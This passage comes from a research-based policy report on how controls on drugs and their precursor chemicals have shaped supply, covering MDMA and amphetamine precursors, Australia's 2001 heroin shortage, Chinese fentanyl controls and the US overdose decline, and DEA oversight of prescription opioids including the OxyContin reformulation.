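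The European Monitoring Centre for Drugs and Drug Addiction (EMCDDA), then the EU's drugs agency, thought enforcement had probably caused the shortage. According to a summary by Russell Webster, it credited joint action in Europe and Asia against PMK suppliers. EMCDDA's *Drug precursor developments in the European Union* (2019) also attributes the scarcity of PMK and safrole to global restrictions, but says only that the fall in MDMA supply "coincided" with that scarcity. Mounteney and colleagues also mention natural shortages of safrole. Controls very likely contributed, since two controlled chemicals and the drug made from them became scarce together, but the timing alone cannot show how much.

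### Designer precursors and the slow response

The shortage gave chemical suppliers a reason to find a replacement. Around 2010 a derivative of PMK became available in China. It could be made without safrole and was not on any control list. MDMA began to return to the European market in 2010 and 2011, and the new tablets were soon stronger than the old ones. In the Netherlands, the share of tested ecstasy tablets containing more than 140 milligrams of MDMA rose from 3 per cent in 2009 to 53 per cent in 2015.

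This derivative was a designer precursor, and the existing controls were badly suited to it. Licences, export notices and reports of suspicious orders depend on a legal trade in which honest companies can notice a dishonest customer. Designer precursors have no such trade, and the companies that make them are often in the illicit business themselves, so they have no reason to report a buyer.

Authorities first seized the PMK derivatives in Europe in 2010, but international controls took another nine years. The derivatives turned up in Dutch drug laboratories in 2015, and the Commission on Narcotic Drugs voted to list them in March 2019. UNODC's *“Ecstasy” precursors* dates the start of international control to November of that year. Suppliers then moved to a close chemical relative that the listing did not cover. It dominated seizures of MDMA precursors from 2022 to 2024, when the Commission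 listed it too.

Amphetamine producers made similar changes after their main precursor, BMK, became hard to obtain between 2006 and 2009. They turned to APAAN, an unlisted chemical, and European authorities seized well over 40 tonnes of it in 2013. The EU controlled APAAN that December, and seizures fell to 11 tonnes in 2014. But a related chemical had already appeared in Europe in 2012, and another followed in 2017, two years before the Commission voted to list the first. Controls had also made BMK expensive. Dutch police figures from 2017 imply that producers using APAAN paid about a tenth as much for their starting material as those who bought BMK on the black market. However, using APAAN required more processing and left more toxic waste.

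Governments have since tried to act earlier. In 2013 the EU gave member states the power to stop unlisted chemicals at the border if there was enough evidence that they were meant for drug production, but some states reported problems using it. When the Commission on Narcotic Drugs listed whole groups of related chemicals in 2024, most of the new entries had never turned up in a seizure, according to the European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2025). They therefore did not meet the 1988 convention's requirement for evidence of illicit use, but every member of the Commission on Narcotic Drugs voted for them. The United States, Canada, Mexico, Argentina and China have also extended their national controls to families of chemicals. In December 2025 the EU proposed new precursor rules, which were still going through the legislative process in June 2026 (Bąkowski, *Proposed EU regulation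 on drug precursors*, 2026).

It is too early to judge the 2024 listings, but MDMA was plentiful that year. *MDMA* (2026), from the EUDA, the EMCDDA's successor, describes historically low prices and high tablet strength. EU seizures of MDMA precursors fell from 63.1 tonnes in 2023 to 23.9 tonnes in 2024, while authorities dismantled 59 MDMA laboratories, up from 36. More than a third of the laboratories made PMK as well as MDMA, so producers were relying less on suppliers of finished PMK. Wastewater tests suggest that consumption may now be falling, with lower readings in 48 of 78 cities in 2025, but the low prices and strong tablets make a shortage an unlikely reason.

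### Heroin in Australia

Australia's heroin came almost entirely from Myanmar. Supply grew quickly during the 1990s, until the price in New South Wales, the largest market, hit a historic low and street purity reached 60 per cent. In January 2001 supply fell abruptly in every state. Degenhardt, Reuter and colleagues (2005), in *Evaluating explanations of the Australian ‘heroin shortage’*, report that people who injected drugs took a median of 80 minutes longer to obtain heroin in January and February than in the previous December. The price rose and purity fell. Users still named heroin as their preferred drug, so they had not simply lost interest in it.

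*The "lessons" of the Australian "heroin shortage"* (Degenhardt, Day and colleagues, 2006) reports that opioid deaths among Australians aged 15 to 54 fell by 65 per cent, from 1,116 in 1999 to 386 in 2001. Deaths stayed near the lower level for the next three years. By contrast, the 1995 ephedrine shortage in the United States largely faded within 18 months.

Some users turned to other drugs. Regular injectors used more cocaine in New South Wales, and more amphetamines and benzodiazepines (sedatives) in Victoria. Some took greater risks when injecting, and violent property crime rose briefly in New South Wales. The Beckley Foundation (2016) notes that cocaine use among drug users had dropped substantially by 2003, but methamphetamine was still easy to obtain. Deaths from other drugs did not rise at first, though stimulant overdose deaths later increased slightly. Australia already had widespread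 drug treatment and needle programmes, which probably limited the harm from switching. A country without them might benefit less from the same shortage.

### Whether arrests caused the shortage

Police and customs officials told the 2005 researchers that six major suppliers dominated heroin trafficking to Australia in the late 1990s. The government increased funding for federal police and customs in 1998, and the two agencies began to work more closely with their counterparts in Asia. Seizures of about a tonne in 1998–99 reportedly led three small and medium-sized suppliers to leave the Australian market. Seizures of a similar size the following year, and arrests of people who arranged large shipments, reportedly persuaded the three largest to send their heroin elsewhere. Heroin was unusually cheap in Australia by then, so suppliers had less profit to justify the added risk.

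This account fits the speed of the collapse, but much of it comes from police interviews and classified briefings, and police had an interest in taking credit. The seizure figures are also hard to reconcile. In 2005 Degenhardt and colleagues described one tonne as about a sixth of annual consumption, which implies that Australians used about six tonnes a year. In 2006 they put seizures in 2000 at just over a tonne and described this as 30 per cent of annual consumption, which implies about three and a half tonnes.

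The 2005 study gives good reasons to doubt most of the other explanations. The Taliban's ban on opium growing cut Afghan production by 94 per cent, but Australia did not depend on Afghan heroin. Opium production in Myanmar had been falling since 1996, but a poor supply there should also have caused shortages in Vancouver and Hong Kong, whose heroin came from the same region, and neither city had one. Some police officers and users believed that Asian producers had switched to methamphetamine, but the producers seem to have made it alongside heroin. It is also unclear why traffickers would abandon Australia for China's growing market, when heroin that cost A$20,000 in Hong Kong sold for A$100,000 in New South Wales. A police campaign in Cabramatta, Sydney's main heroin market, began only in July 2001, six months after supply collapsed.

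Two other researchers, Paul Dietze and John Fitzgerald, argued that the late 1990s had been an exceptional glut and that 2001 might have been a return to normal. The 2006 paper responded with a statistical analysis that separated the changes over time in 17 data series from New South Wales into distinct patterns. The largest pattern, which accounted for 47 per cent of the variation, divided the months before January 2001 from those after it. The peak of the glut appeared in a second pattern that accounted for 8 per cent. This is good evidence of a sharp break in 2001. The paper also concludes that the glut and the shortage were independent events because the two patterns were uncorrelated. That does not follow, since the method always produces uncorrelated patterns. The glut may well have mattered, since it left Australia dependent on a few large importers.

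Arrests and seizures therefore probably contributed to the shortage, together with low profits and weaker supply from Myanmar. Holland, Stevens and colleagues (2022), in *Analysis of the UK Government's 10-Year Drugs Strategy*, are more sceptical. They count the Australian shortage among several temporary reductions whose causes remain unclear, because similar enforcement elsewhere has not had the same effect. Conditions for enforcement were also unusually favourable in Australia, an island with a fairly small market and a few dominant importers. Even there, less experienced groups soon brought in smaller amounts of heroin, often using couriers who carried it inside their bodies. This new trade was smaller and less reliable, but it had no central figures whose arrest could stop it.

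### Why methaqualone stayed scarce

All three markets were vulnerable because they had few suppliers, but that did not determine how long the shortages lasted. Haislip's targets were legal factories, which a government could order to stop making the drug. The officials he met in Budapest had no patients who needed it and little to gain from defending the trade. Australia's heroin suppliers were already criminals. Police could frighten them away from one country, but opium was still available to anyone willing to replace them.

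Methaqualone traffickers also had no easy substitute for the powder. MDMA producers had a substitute for their restricted precursor within about two years, because chemical companies could design an unlisted one and sell it openly. Methamphetamine producers could use cold medicines, which were exempt from the 1988 law, an exemption Haislip later admitted was a mistake. Congress closed the legal American market for methaqualone before it could become a similar source.

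The American control on methaqualone held because governments could close the main factories and too few people had a strong enough reason to replace them. Its main weakness was that it depended on the second condition. South African demand supported clandestine production for decades, and American demand might have done the same if users had lacked other sedatives and traffickers had lacked other drugs to sell.

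## Fentanyl: Chinese controls on the drug and its ingredients

American officials have asked China for the same kind of help with fentanyl that Haislip got with methaqualone. Fentanyl is a synthetic opioid that doctors use for severe pain. Dealers in the United States and Canada began substituting it for heroin around 2014 because it was cheaper, according to a *Foreign Affairs* article, *What Drove Down America's Fentanyl Deaths?* (2026). The fentanyl came first from China and later from Mexican laboratories that used Chinese chemicals. American deaths involving synthetic opioids, mostly fentanyl, fell from 72,776 in 2023 to 47,735 in 2024. Researchers disagree about whether China contributed much to the decline.

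### A class rule in place of a list

On 1 April 2019 the Chinese government announced that it would control all fentanyl-related substances from 1 May. *China's Role in America's Fentanyl Crisis* (Liu, 2026), written testimony to a House subcommittee, notes that the order defined these substances by their chemical structure, so it did not have to name each one.

If the law lists banned drugs one by one, a seller can stay ahead of officials by making small changes to the fentanyl molecule. A class rule describes the core of the molecule and the variations it covers, so a variant is illegal before anyone has produced it. The American analogue law has a similar aim, but a court has to decide afterwards whether a drug is similar enough to a controlled one. The drawback of a class rule is that it also covers untested compounds, some of which may be harmless or medically useful.

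The Chinese rule seems to have achieved its immediate aim. Before 2019, American officials worried mainly about finished fentanyl shipped directly from China. Afterwards the trade moved to the ingredients, which the rule did not cover. Mexican criminal groups bought precursors from Chinese companies and made the drug in secret laboratories (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Total American overdose deaths rose from about 92,000 in 2020 to 107,941 in 2022, while the rule was in force. The pandemic probably accounts for part of the increase, so these figures cannot show how many people would have died without the rule. But closing the direct route did not create a lasting shortage.

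Chinese regulators have a harder job controlling the precursors than fentanyl-type drugs themselves. Official Chinese figures, which nobody has independently verified, put legal production of these drugs at about 85 kilograms in 2023. Five companies had approval to make them, and none of the exports went to North America. An agency can closely supervise an industry of that size. The precursors come from a much larger chemical industry that also supplies makers of medicines, pesticides, plastics and electronics, and only some of its firms and brokers sell to traffickers.

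### Signs of a shortage from 2023

In *Did the illicit fentanyl trade experience a supply shock?* (2026), Vangelov, Humphreys and colleagues suggested that a major disruption in the trade caused deaths to fall sharply from mid- or late 2023 through 2024. They combined American and Canadian government data with discussions on Reddit.

Fentanyl powder tested by the DEA was around 25 per cent pure in 2023 and 11 per cent pure by the end of 2024. If the street price of a gram stayed the same, a pure gram became more than twice as expensive. Over the same period, Reddit users increasingly reported shortages. Fentanyl seizures fell from 29,000 kilograms in 2023 to 23,000 in 2024, according to DEA data reported by EMS1, a news site for emergency workers. Each of these signs is weak alone, since seizures also depend on policing and Reddit users may not be typical of people who take fentanyl. Peter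 Reuter, who co-wrote the study, also told EMS1 that prices had not fallen, though they should have if users were simply losing interest.

The Canadian evidence is more striking because deaths there fell at about the same time as American deaths, under very different drug policies. Most illegal fentanyl in the United States comes from Mexico, while Canada has its own producers, so a police campaign or a cartel decision in Mexico should have had much less effect in Canada. Producers in both Mexico and Canada rely on Chinese chemicals, and *What Drove Down America's Fentanyl Deaths?*, by three of the study's authors, argues that this points to China as the source of the shortage. Jonathan Caulkins, one of the three, left open whether official action or something else in China was responsible in the Washington Examiner's *Reduced fentanyl supply likely contributed to drop in US overdoses*.

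Timing is the main weakness in the argument that official action caused the fentanyl shortage. American deaths began to fall in June 2023, but Presidents Biden and Xi did not agree to resume drug cooperation until November. The paper acknowledges this gap, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. China warned its chemical exporters about drug-related sales that November, and its next precursor listings took effect in September 2024. The US Justice Department charged three Chinese chemical companies in June 2023, but those charges could hardly have caused a street shortage within weeks. Chinese authorities have shut down some suppliers since 2023, and they may have acted quietly before the November agreement.

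Vangelov and colleagues wrote only that the disruption was "possibly tied" to Chinese government actions. The University of Maryland went further in its announcement of the study, *Global Fentanyl Supply Disruption Led to Drop in Opioid Overdose Deaths* (Driscoll, 2026), calling Chinese precursor restrictions the most likely reason that fentanyl became scarcer. It added that nobody knows how long the decline will last.

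### Regional deaths and the purity data

Dasgupta, Sibley and colleagues (2026), in *Fentanyl purity and overdose decline*, tested whether purity drives deaths. If it does, they reasoned, deaths should rise when purity rises as well as fall when it falls. They compared monthly purity figures from a DEA chart with fentanyl death rates in each of the four US Census regions.

| Region | Change in death rate while purity doubled (July 2022 to September 2023) | Change in death rate while purity halved (October 2023 to September 2024) |
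|---|---|---|
| Northeast | −20.3% | −48.8% |
| Midwest | −45.4% | −47.5% |
| South | −15.1% | −46.5% |
| West | +9.0% | −44.2% |

Deaths fell in three of the four regions while purity doubled. Purity was still close to its peak in September 2023, three months after national deaths began to fall.

Two series that both drift downwards will usually correlate, even if unrelated. The researchers therefore removed each series' trend and momentum, and tested whether an unexpected change in purity coincided with an unexpected change in deaths in the same month. While purity was rising, it explained almost none of the variation in deaths in the Northeast, Midwest or South. The estimate for the West was larger but not statistically significant. While purity was falling, the association became statistically significant in the Northeast and Midwest.

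As a further check, they compared deaths with inflation and consumer sentiment, which cannot directly cause overdoses. Before any adjustment, deaths correlated at 0.63 with inflation and −0.73 with consumer sentiment. Both correlations are stronger than the 0.37 that Vangelov and colleagues reported for purity, so the purity correlation is poor evidence of a cause.

After adjustment, however, the correlations with inflation and sentiment both changed sign, while purity kept a positive and statistically significant association with national deaths over the full period. Each percentage point of purity was associated with 0.026 more deaths per 100,000 people a month. At face value, the 13.5-point fall in purity would account for between a third and a half of the decline in deaths in each region. Dasgupta and colleagues have good reasons to distrust this estimate, since the model's errors were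 still correlated over time and the association came mainly from the months when both series were falling. But their regional tests used only 12 or 15 monthly observations each, so the tests could easily have missed a real effect.

The purity data may be misleading. During 2023 and 2024 the DEA temporarily focused its testing on wholesale seizures of 800 grams or more, which tend to be purer, and this could have made national purity appear to jump and then fall back. The sampling was also uneven, with 44 per cent of the 2023 powder samples coming from the South and only 14 per cent from the West. The data are too poor to establish that there was a national shortage, and their mismatch with regional deaths does not rule one out. British Columbia has better data because services there test drugs that people intend to use. Each extra percentage point of fentanyl there was associated with 0.072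 more drug deaths per 100,000 people, although the figure varied widely between districts.

The timing of the peak in deaths is stronger evidence against a single cause. *Causes of the recent rise & decline in US overdose deaths* (Dasgupta, 2026) reports that overdose death rates peaked in 25 states in 2020 or 2021, and in another 20 before mid-2023. A shortage that began in 2023 cannot explain why deaths began to fall in those states, but it could help explain why the decline in every region was fastest in 2024.

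### Fentanyl's share of seizures

In *Proportion of Fentanyl Reports in Illicit Drug Seizures and Opioid Mortality*, Dahlen, Lei and colleagues (2026) measured supply differently, by the share of illicit drug seizures that contained fentanyl. That share fell from its peak of 28.8 per cent to 23.2 per cent in the autumn of 2024, while the monthly opioid death rate halved. Comparing states over time, they estimated that each percentage-point drop in the share was associated with 0.018 fewer deaths per 100,000 people a month. The 5.6-point fall corresponded to about 340 fewer deaths a month, or 9.2 per cent of the total decline.

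Supply could still have accounted for much more than 9.2 per cent. A seizure counts the same whether the powder is 25 per cent fentanyl or 11 per cent, so this measure misses a fall in purity. The model also includes a separate nationwide effect for each month, which absorbs any change that affects all states at once. If a shortage of Chinese chemicals reduced supply across the country, the model would attribute much of its effect to these monthly terms instead of to supply.

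### Fentanyl in urine and other explanations

Urine tests measure what people have taken, so they do not depend on which seizures the DEA sampled. *Decreasing fentanyl concentrations in urinalysis results for methadone treatment admissions* (Giangrande and Swartz, 2026) covers 339 people who entered a Chicago methadone programme between 2023 and 2025. Among those who tested positive for fentanyl, concentrations were about 54 per cent lower in 2024 than in 2023, and 72 per cent lower in 2025. Morphine levels stayed about the same, which suggests the change was specific to fentanyl.

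National data show a similar fall outside the West. *Trends in Drug Form at Overdose Death Scenes and in Fentanyl Concentrations* (Tanz, Whitley and colleagues, 2026) used tests of people in addiction treatment to track fentanyl concentrations. From early 2023 to the third quarter of 2026, concentrations fell by 38 per cent in the Northeast, 34 per cent in the Midwest and 65 per cent in the South. In the West they fell by 59 per cent until the third quarter of 2024, then rose by 268 per cent, to about 50 per cent above their starting level. Powder, which is generally stronger, was replacing counterfeit pills there.

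People in treatment may differ from other users, but it is now fairly clear that many Americans were taking in less fentanyl in 2024 than in 2023. The cause is much less certain. Producers may have lacked chemicals, dealers may have added other drugs, or users may have cut down.

Trends that began before 2023 may also explain some of the decline. In *Why have overdose deaths decreased?*, Dowell, Nataraj and colleagues (2025) at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention stress what they call fentanyl saturation. Deaths rise quickly while fentanyl is replacing heroin, because people used to heroin suddenly face a much stronger drug. Once the replacement is nearly complete, fewer people remain to make the switch. The number of people misusing opioids had also been falling since 2015. The researchers estimate that about 110,000 more people would have died between 2016 and 2023 if that number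 had stayed constant. These gradual changes fit the early peaks in many states, but they are a less convincing explanation for deaths almost halving in a year.

Midgette and Reuter (2026), in *Exploring the sources of the decline in US drug overdoses*, judged that the effects of wider distribution of naloxone, which reverses overdoses, and changes in prescribing were too small to explain the fall. They said two changes in supply may have contributed, but they could not estimate the effect of a fifth, epidemiological factor. Reuter has a stake in the answer because he co-wrote the supply-shock study. Recovery from the pandemic is another possible cause, though the downturn began well after lockdowns had ended and continued for two years.

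A shortage probably contributed to the decline, given the urine tests and the parallel fall in Canada. The evidence that Chinese authorities caused the shortage is weaker. Singer (2026), in *The Overdose Decline and the Limits of Single-Cause Explanations*, accepts that a shortage may have played a part but thinks the original study gives too much weight to Chinese controls and too little to illegal markets' ability to adapt.

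### Listing chemicals one at a time

Since 2024 China has extended its precursor controls in small steps. It added seven chemicals to its domestic list in September 2024, including three used for fentanyl, and two more in July 2025. In November 2025 it announced that exporters would need permits to send 13 chemicals to the United States, Canada or Mexico. The number rose to 16 in May 2026. Xinhua's *China expands export control on precursor chemicals to U.S., Mexico, Canada* (2026) reports that it rose to 18 on 22 September, with immediate effect.

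The permits cover the listed chemicals and their salts, but a supplier can offer an unlisted substitute, as MDMA precursor makers did. Chinese officials have tried to prevent such substitutions with public warnings. In May 2026 they warned about eight further chemicals, and in September about the diversion of two chemicals, according to China Daily's *Misuse of two chemicals in drugs flagged* (2026).

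China's export rules also depend on the destination. They require permits for 41 chemicals going to Myanmar, Laos or Afghanistan and 18 going to North America, but no permits for shipments elsewhere. A Mexican producer might therefore obtain a listed chemical through a third country, unless another control stopped it on the way.

It is still unclear how strictly China enforces its lists. Liu argues that Congress should judge the lists by the number of permits refused, shipments seized, suppliers prosecuted and companies closed, but few such figures are public. China says that by June 2024 it had blocked or removed more than 140,000 illegal online advertisements, but suppliers can post new ones. The case of Hubei Aoks is better evidence of action. When American prosecutors announced charges against the company in November 2024, they said that Chinese police had made arrests and that the company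 had been dissolved.

Investigators can also look for suppliers by tracing payments. The US Treasury alleges that three Mexican financial institutions handled payments of about $2.1 million, $1.5 million and $1 million to Chinese companies linked to precursor shipments. These amounts are probably a small fraction of the trade, but they suggest that investigators may have to find fairly small transfers within an enormous volume of legal commerce.

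### Cooperation as a bargaining tool

China's willingness to help has risen and fallen with its wider relations with the United States. It adopted the class rule during Donald Trump's first term, but suspended counternarcotics talks in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House, visited Taiwan. The talks resumed after the 2023 summit, and a joint working group first met in January 2024. China says the two sides have exchanged information more than a hundred times since then.

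The second Trump administration relied more on pressure. In February 2025 it imposed tariffs on Chinese goods over fentanyl. China responded with a report defending its record, and its foreign minister accused Washington of repaying goodwill with tariffs. The two presidents met in South Korea that October. Within weeks, China announced the first export permits and the United States modified the tariffs. ABC News' *China expands export control on drug precursors ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) notes that the May 2026 extension also followed a summit, while the September extension came just before one. China made both extensions after the Supreme Court struck down the fentanyl tariff in February 2026, so that tariff was no longer a source of pressure.

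Tariffs may have helped bring about new rules, but Liu warns that they can encourage China to make visible announcements without sustained local enforcement. Chinese leaders have little domestic reason to do more, because China reports no fentanyl abuse problem of its own. Reuter described this imbalance to Domino Theory as "quite fundamental". Hungary had no methaqualone problem either, but its officials agreed to end production within days. China can gain more from cooperating gradually, because each new control gives it something to offer at the next summit.

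American politicians also have an incentive to credit diplomacy before there is enough evidence. *Foreign Policy Outcomes Can Be Hard to Measure. This One Isn't* (Prescott, 2026) cites the supply-shock study as evidence that policy and diplomatic attention helped to reduce deaths. In November 2026 the White House claimed that most of the fall in overdose deaths had come in the previous 18 months, according to NPR's *As overdose deaths fall, White House makes misleading claims* (2026). Annual overdose deaths fell by about 25,600 in 2024, before Trump returned to office, and by about 10,800 in 2025, according to provisional figures.

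### Precursor control while the cause is unsettled

If Chinese enforcement did cause the shortage, it saved far more lives than any earlier precursor control in this history, and its effect has already lasted longer than the American ephedrine shortage of 1995. This would be good evidence that restricting chemicals can do more than seizing finished drugs, which traffickers "can usually just replace", as Caulkins wrote in an article carried by the Inter-American Dialogue (2026). But other governments would still not know what to copy, because nobody has identified which raids, closures or warnings caused the shortage.

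If the shortage had another cause, there is no clear evidence that controls on fentanyl precursors have saved lives. China's best-documented intervention would still be the 2019 class rule, and its main measurable result was to move production to Mexico.

Fentanyl concentrations in the West were still well above their 2024 low after two rounds of export permits, so some producers evidently had enough chemicals to make strong powder. Precursor controls can keep fentanyl scarce only while China actively polices its suppliers and producers cannot buy what they need elsewhere. The first condition depends heavily on relations between Washington and Beijing, and the second becomes harder to meet as chemists find substitutes.

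## Prescription opioids: a licensing system and its failures

The American opioid crisis began inside the licensing system that fentanyl traffickers bypass. From the late 1990s, licensed companies made and shipped rapidly growing amounts of prescription painkillers, which reached people who misused them as well as patients in pain. The Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) had authorised the production and held records of the shipments. Nearly 80 per cent of people who began misusing illicit opioids in the 2000s had started with a prescription opioid, according to the Justice Department Inspector General's *Review of the Drug Enforcement Administration's Regulatory and Enforcement Efforts* (2019).

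### What the DEA could see

Oxycodone, a Schedule II opioid, is the active ingredient in OxyContin, which Purdue Pharma introduced in 1996. The DEA knows from registrations who may handle the drug and where. Before any tablets are made, it also learns from quota applications how much each firm expects to produce. Firms that make the bulk ingredient and firms that turn it into tablets need separate quotas, so the agency has figures for both stages.

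Once the drug leaves the factory, about 1,100 manufacturers and distributors report their stocks, purchases and sales to the DEA's central database, ARCOS. *Comparing the effects of decreasing prescription opioid shipments* (Lundstrom, Dai and colleagues, 2024) used ARCOS records from West Virginia that list each shipment's sender, recipient, date, tablet count and tablet strength. With records like these, an official can see that one pharmacy is buying far more oxycodone than its neighbours. But ARCOS does not show which doctors wrote the prescriptions or which patients received the tablets. State databases hold that information, and some states restrict federal investigators' access to it.

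Suspicious-order reports can provide an earlier warning than ARCOS, which records sales that have already happened. A distributor often knows its customers and can notice an unusual order before shipping it.

The DEA, which had 1.7 million registrants, made poor use of all these sources. It inspected manufacturers and distributors before registering them but rarely did the same for doctors or pharmacists, and only two of its field divisions routinely investigated new pharmacies. Otherwise, it relied largely on applicants to disclose their own past misconduct. Someone who lost a registration could apply for another the next day. The DEA re-registered one dentist with a criminal record and a 25-year history of substance abuse after he had surrendered his registration twice.

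The shipment data arrived late. Some firms reported monthly and others quarterly, so analysts waited for a full year of data before they chose targets for investigation. They could not identify a problem that emerged in early 2018 until some time in 2019. About 1,400 firms had a duty to report suspicious orders, but the database of these reports covered only eight firms. The others had sent their reports to local DEA offices, which never uploaded them. When the inspectors asked for those reports, the DEA could not find them.

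### Quotas that followed demand

Purdue promoted OxyContin aggressively for chronic pain. OxyContin prescriptions for pain unrelated to cancer rose from about 670,000 in 1997 to 6.2 million in 2002. Each tablet held a large dose designed for slow release, but users could get the whole dose at once by crushing the tablet. Some obtained tablets by theft or forged prescriptions. Others visited several doctors until one agreed to prescribe, or went to "pill mills", clinics that supplied large amounts of opioids without a legitimate medical purpose. A tablet from a pill mill could pass only through registered handlers before reaching the buyer, with a prescription to justify the sale.

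The DEA noticed the growth in OxyContin sales and in 2002 gave Purdue a smaller quota than it had requested. But the agency then let the national oxycodone quota rise from 34,482 kilograms in 2002 to 153,750 kilograms in 2013, enough for roughly five billion 30-milligram tablets. The DEA reduced the quota by less than 10 per cent over the next three years, then cut it by about a quarter in 2017. The 2026 quota is about a third of the 2013 peak.

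The law required the DEA to allow enough production for medical needs, and the agency had told congressional auditors that this level was hard to determine. Heavy prescribing made the apparent need larger, and a quota based on prescriptions will rise to supply even a pill mill's customers if they count as patients. But the DEA's rules already allowed the administrator to consider "any relevant factor", and the acting administrator relied on that provision to make the 2017 cut. The department added diversion to the rules as an explicit factor only in 2018.

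### Suspending a licensed firm

The DEA's strongest tool against a registered firm or doctor is an immediate suspension order, which bars them from handling controlled drugs even before a hearing. The agency used it heavily in Florida, then a centre of the pill-mill trade. Two operations there in 2011 and 2012 led to 118 arrests, the closure of at least 40 pain clinics and suspension orders against 63 registrations.

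Acting against a large distributor was harder. In February 2012 Cardinal Health persuaded a federal judge to block a suspension order temporarily, because the DEA had not shown how the company posed an imminent threat. The agency presented more evidence later that month, and the judge let the order take effect. According to a DEA lawyer, the judge said he would never have blocked it if he had seen all the evidence at the start. A manager involved in the case told the inspectors that the agency's use of suspension orders began to "slow down" afterwards.

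The inspectors counted both these orders and orders to show cause, which begin proceedings to revoke a registration but let the firm or doctor keep operating in the meantime.

| Fiscal year | Immediate suspension orders | Orders to show cause |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 38 | 65 |
| 2011 | 59 | 65 |
| 2012 | 45 | 55 |
| 2013 | 14 | 43 |
| 2014 | 8 | 32 |
| 2015 | 5 | 62 |
| 2016 | 10 | 56 |
| 2017 | 6 | 79 |

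In April 2016 Congress made suspension harder by passing the Ensuring Patient Access and Effective Drug Enforcement Act, which requires the DEA to show a substantial likelihood of an immediate threat of death, serious injury or drug abuse. Robert Patterson, a former acting head of the agency, told the inspectors that harm from a year earlier would not meet this standard. The law may have prevented a recovery in the use of suspension orders, but it cannot have caused the earlier fall from 59 to five.

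The end of the Florida operations accounts for part of that fall, and some registrants gave up their registrations voluntarily. The agency was also badly organised. Patterson described relations between its investigators and its lawyers as "toxic", and investigators became reluctant to bring cases. Headquarters judged field offices on whether they completed a fixed schedule of inspections. One office ran its own campaign against pharmacies that dispensed large amounts of pills, which led to 134 surrendered registrations. The office's manager felt her superiors just wanted the scheduled inspections done.

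The slower procedure left more time for diversion. Between 2010 and 2017, the head of the DEA took an average of 302 days to make a final decision after receiving a judge's recommendation. The average fell to 103 days by 2017, but that figure covers only four cases and excludes any still pending.

### The reformulation of OxyContin

In August 2010 Purdue stopped shipping the original OxyContin, a popular drug of misuse, and replaced it nationwide with a tablet that was much harder to crush. The company's main motive was probably commercial rather than public health. In *Purdue's development of abuse-deterrent formulation opioids as a response to market competition*, DiMario, Knight and colleagues (2026) examined more than 80 internal documents and found that Purdue first pursued the reformulation to protect its patents from a generic competitor, then slowed the work after winning its patent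 case in 2006.

The new tablet reduced misuse of OxyContin, but heroin deaths rose sharply. *Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes* (Alpert, Powell and Pacula, 2018) compared states to test whether the two were connected. Before 2010, the share of people who reported misusing OxyContin in the past year ranged from 0.26 per cent in Illinois to 1.15 per cent in Rhode Island. If the reformulation pushed users towards heroin, heroin deaths should have risen most where OxyContin misuse had been most common.

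Before the change, states with high and low misuse had similar heroin death rates and trends. Afterwards, heroin deaths rose more in states where earlier misuse was higher. Each extra percentage point of earlier misuse was associated with 2.2 to 3.6 more heroin deaths per 100,000 people in 2013, depending on what else the model included. This implies two to three more heroin deaths per 100,000 in a state like Rhode Island than in a state like Illinois. The average before the change was about one per 100,000. Earlier misuse of painkillers in general did not predict the increase, which makes a broader crackdown on opioids a less likely cause.

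Alpert and colleagues estimate that the reformulation may account for as much as 80 per cent of the national rise in heroin deaths between 2010 and 2013. This figure is less certain than the comparison between states because it extends those differences to the whole country, where heroin was also becoming cheaper and easier to buy. Alpert and colleagues found no net effect on total overdose deaths, because the rise in heroin deaths offset any fall in deaths from prescription opioids.

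Evans, Lieber and Power (2019), in *How the Reformulation of OxyContin Ignited the Heroin Epidemic*, tested every month from 2009 to 2011 as a possible turning point and chose the one that best fitted the data. Oxycodone prescriptions stopped rising in August 2010, and heroin deaths began to climb in September. None of the seven other opioids they examined in ARCOS showed a statistically significant downturn in that quarter, so a general change in prescribing is unlikely.

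They also divided states into four groups by whether oxycodone shipments and heroin deaths had been high or low before the change. Heroin deaths accelerated most where both had been high, with the monthly death rate rising fast enough to double in about a year and a half. Users evidently switched more readily where heroin was already easy to find.

Evans and colleagues conclude that a heroin death replaced each prescription-opioid death that the new tablet prevented. The evidence for this one-for-one replacement is weaker than the evidence that people switched. They could not detect a change in the national trend of combined deaths, but their test could have missed a modest improvement. Combined deaths did grow more slowly in three of the four groups of states.

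In a later study, Lundstrom and colleagues question how much of the shift to illicit opioids to attribute to one brand, OxyContin. They point out that most of the opioid tablets shipped to West Virginia between 2006 and 2014 were generic oxycodone or hydrocodone, another prescription opioid. Total shipments of the two drugs peaked in the third quarter of 2011 and had fallen by 15 per cent by the end of 2014. When they compared models of overdose deaths with turning points at different dates, the peak in shipments fitted the shift better than OxyContin's reformulation did. They also cite an analysis suggesting that most people who misused OxyContin switched first to generic versions.

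This is a reasonable challenge to the 80 per cent estimate, but it does not rule out a large effect. The study covers one state, the two dates are only a year apart, and the difference in fit was small. The reformulation may also have contributed to the fall in shipments. Given the abrupt national change in September 2010 and the differences between states, the reformulation was probably a major cause of the rise in heroin deaths, though not the only one.

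Both accounts describe people moving from a legal product to an illegal one after the legal supply tightened. This shift continued for years. Powell and Pacula, in *The Evolving Consequences of Oxycontin Reformulation on Drug Overdoses*, found that the reformulation helped illicit markets grow, and that the states most exposed to it later had disproportionate increases in deaths involving synthetic opioids. For *The influence of transformations in supply on methamphetamine initiation*, Mars, Ondocsin and colleagues (2024) interviewed people who injected drugs in West Virginia. Of the 28 who could clearly recall the order in which they started each drug, 25 had moved from pills to heroin or fentanyl and then added methamphetamine. The sample was small and came mainly from one syringe programme, so it cannot show how common this path was.

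Tighter control of prescription opioids would have done less harm if it had come before so many people became dependent. By 2010, restrictions on pills had to be combined with treatment for people already using them, or many would buy other drugs instead.

### Estimates and permits in international trade

International trade in legal narcotics has an additional check because two governments must approve each shipment. Under the 1961 convention, each government estimates how much of each drug its country will need in the coming year. The INCB reviews these estimates, which limit what the country may import. For each shipment, the importing government issues a permit, and the exporting government must see it before issuing its own. A trafficker who wants to divert a shipment using false paperwork therefore has to deceive officials in two countries. An INCB platform now lets governments exchange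 permits electronically, which makes forgery harder.

The system handles a large trade. According to the International Drug Policy Consortium's *The International Narcotics Control Board (INCB) report for 2024* (2025), in 2024 the INCB reviewed and approved more than 3,800 estimates and set 380 annual estimates, covering over 1,500 tons of narcotic drugs. The INCB credits the system for the low diversion it reported in February 2026, but it gave no rate or quantity in its announcement.

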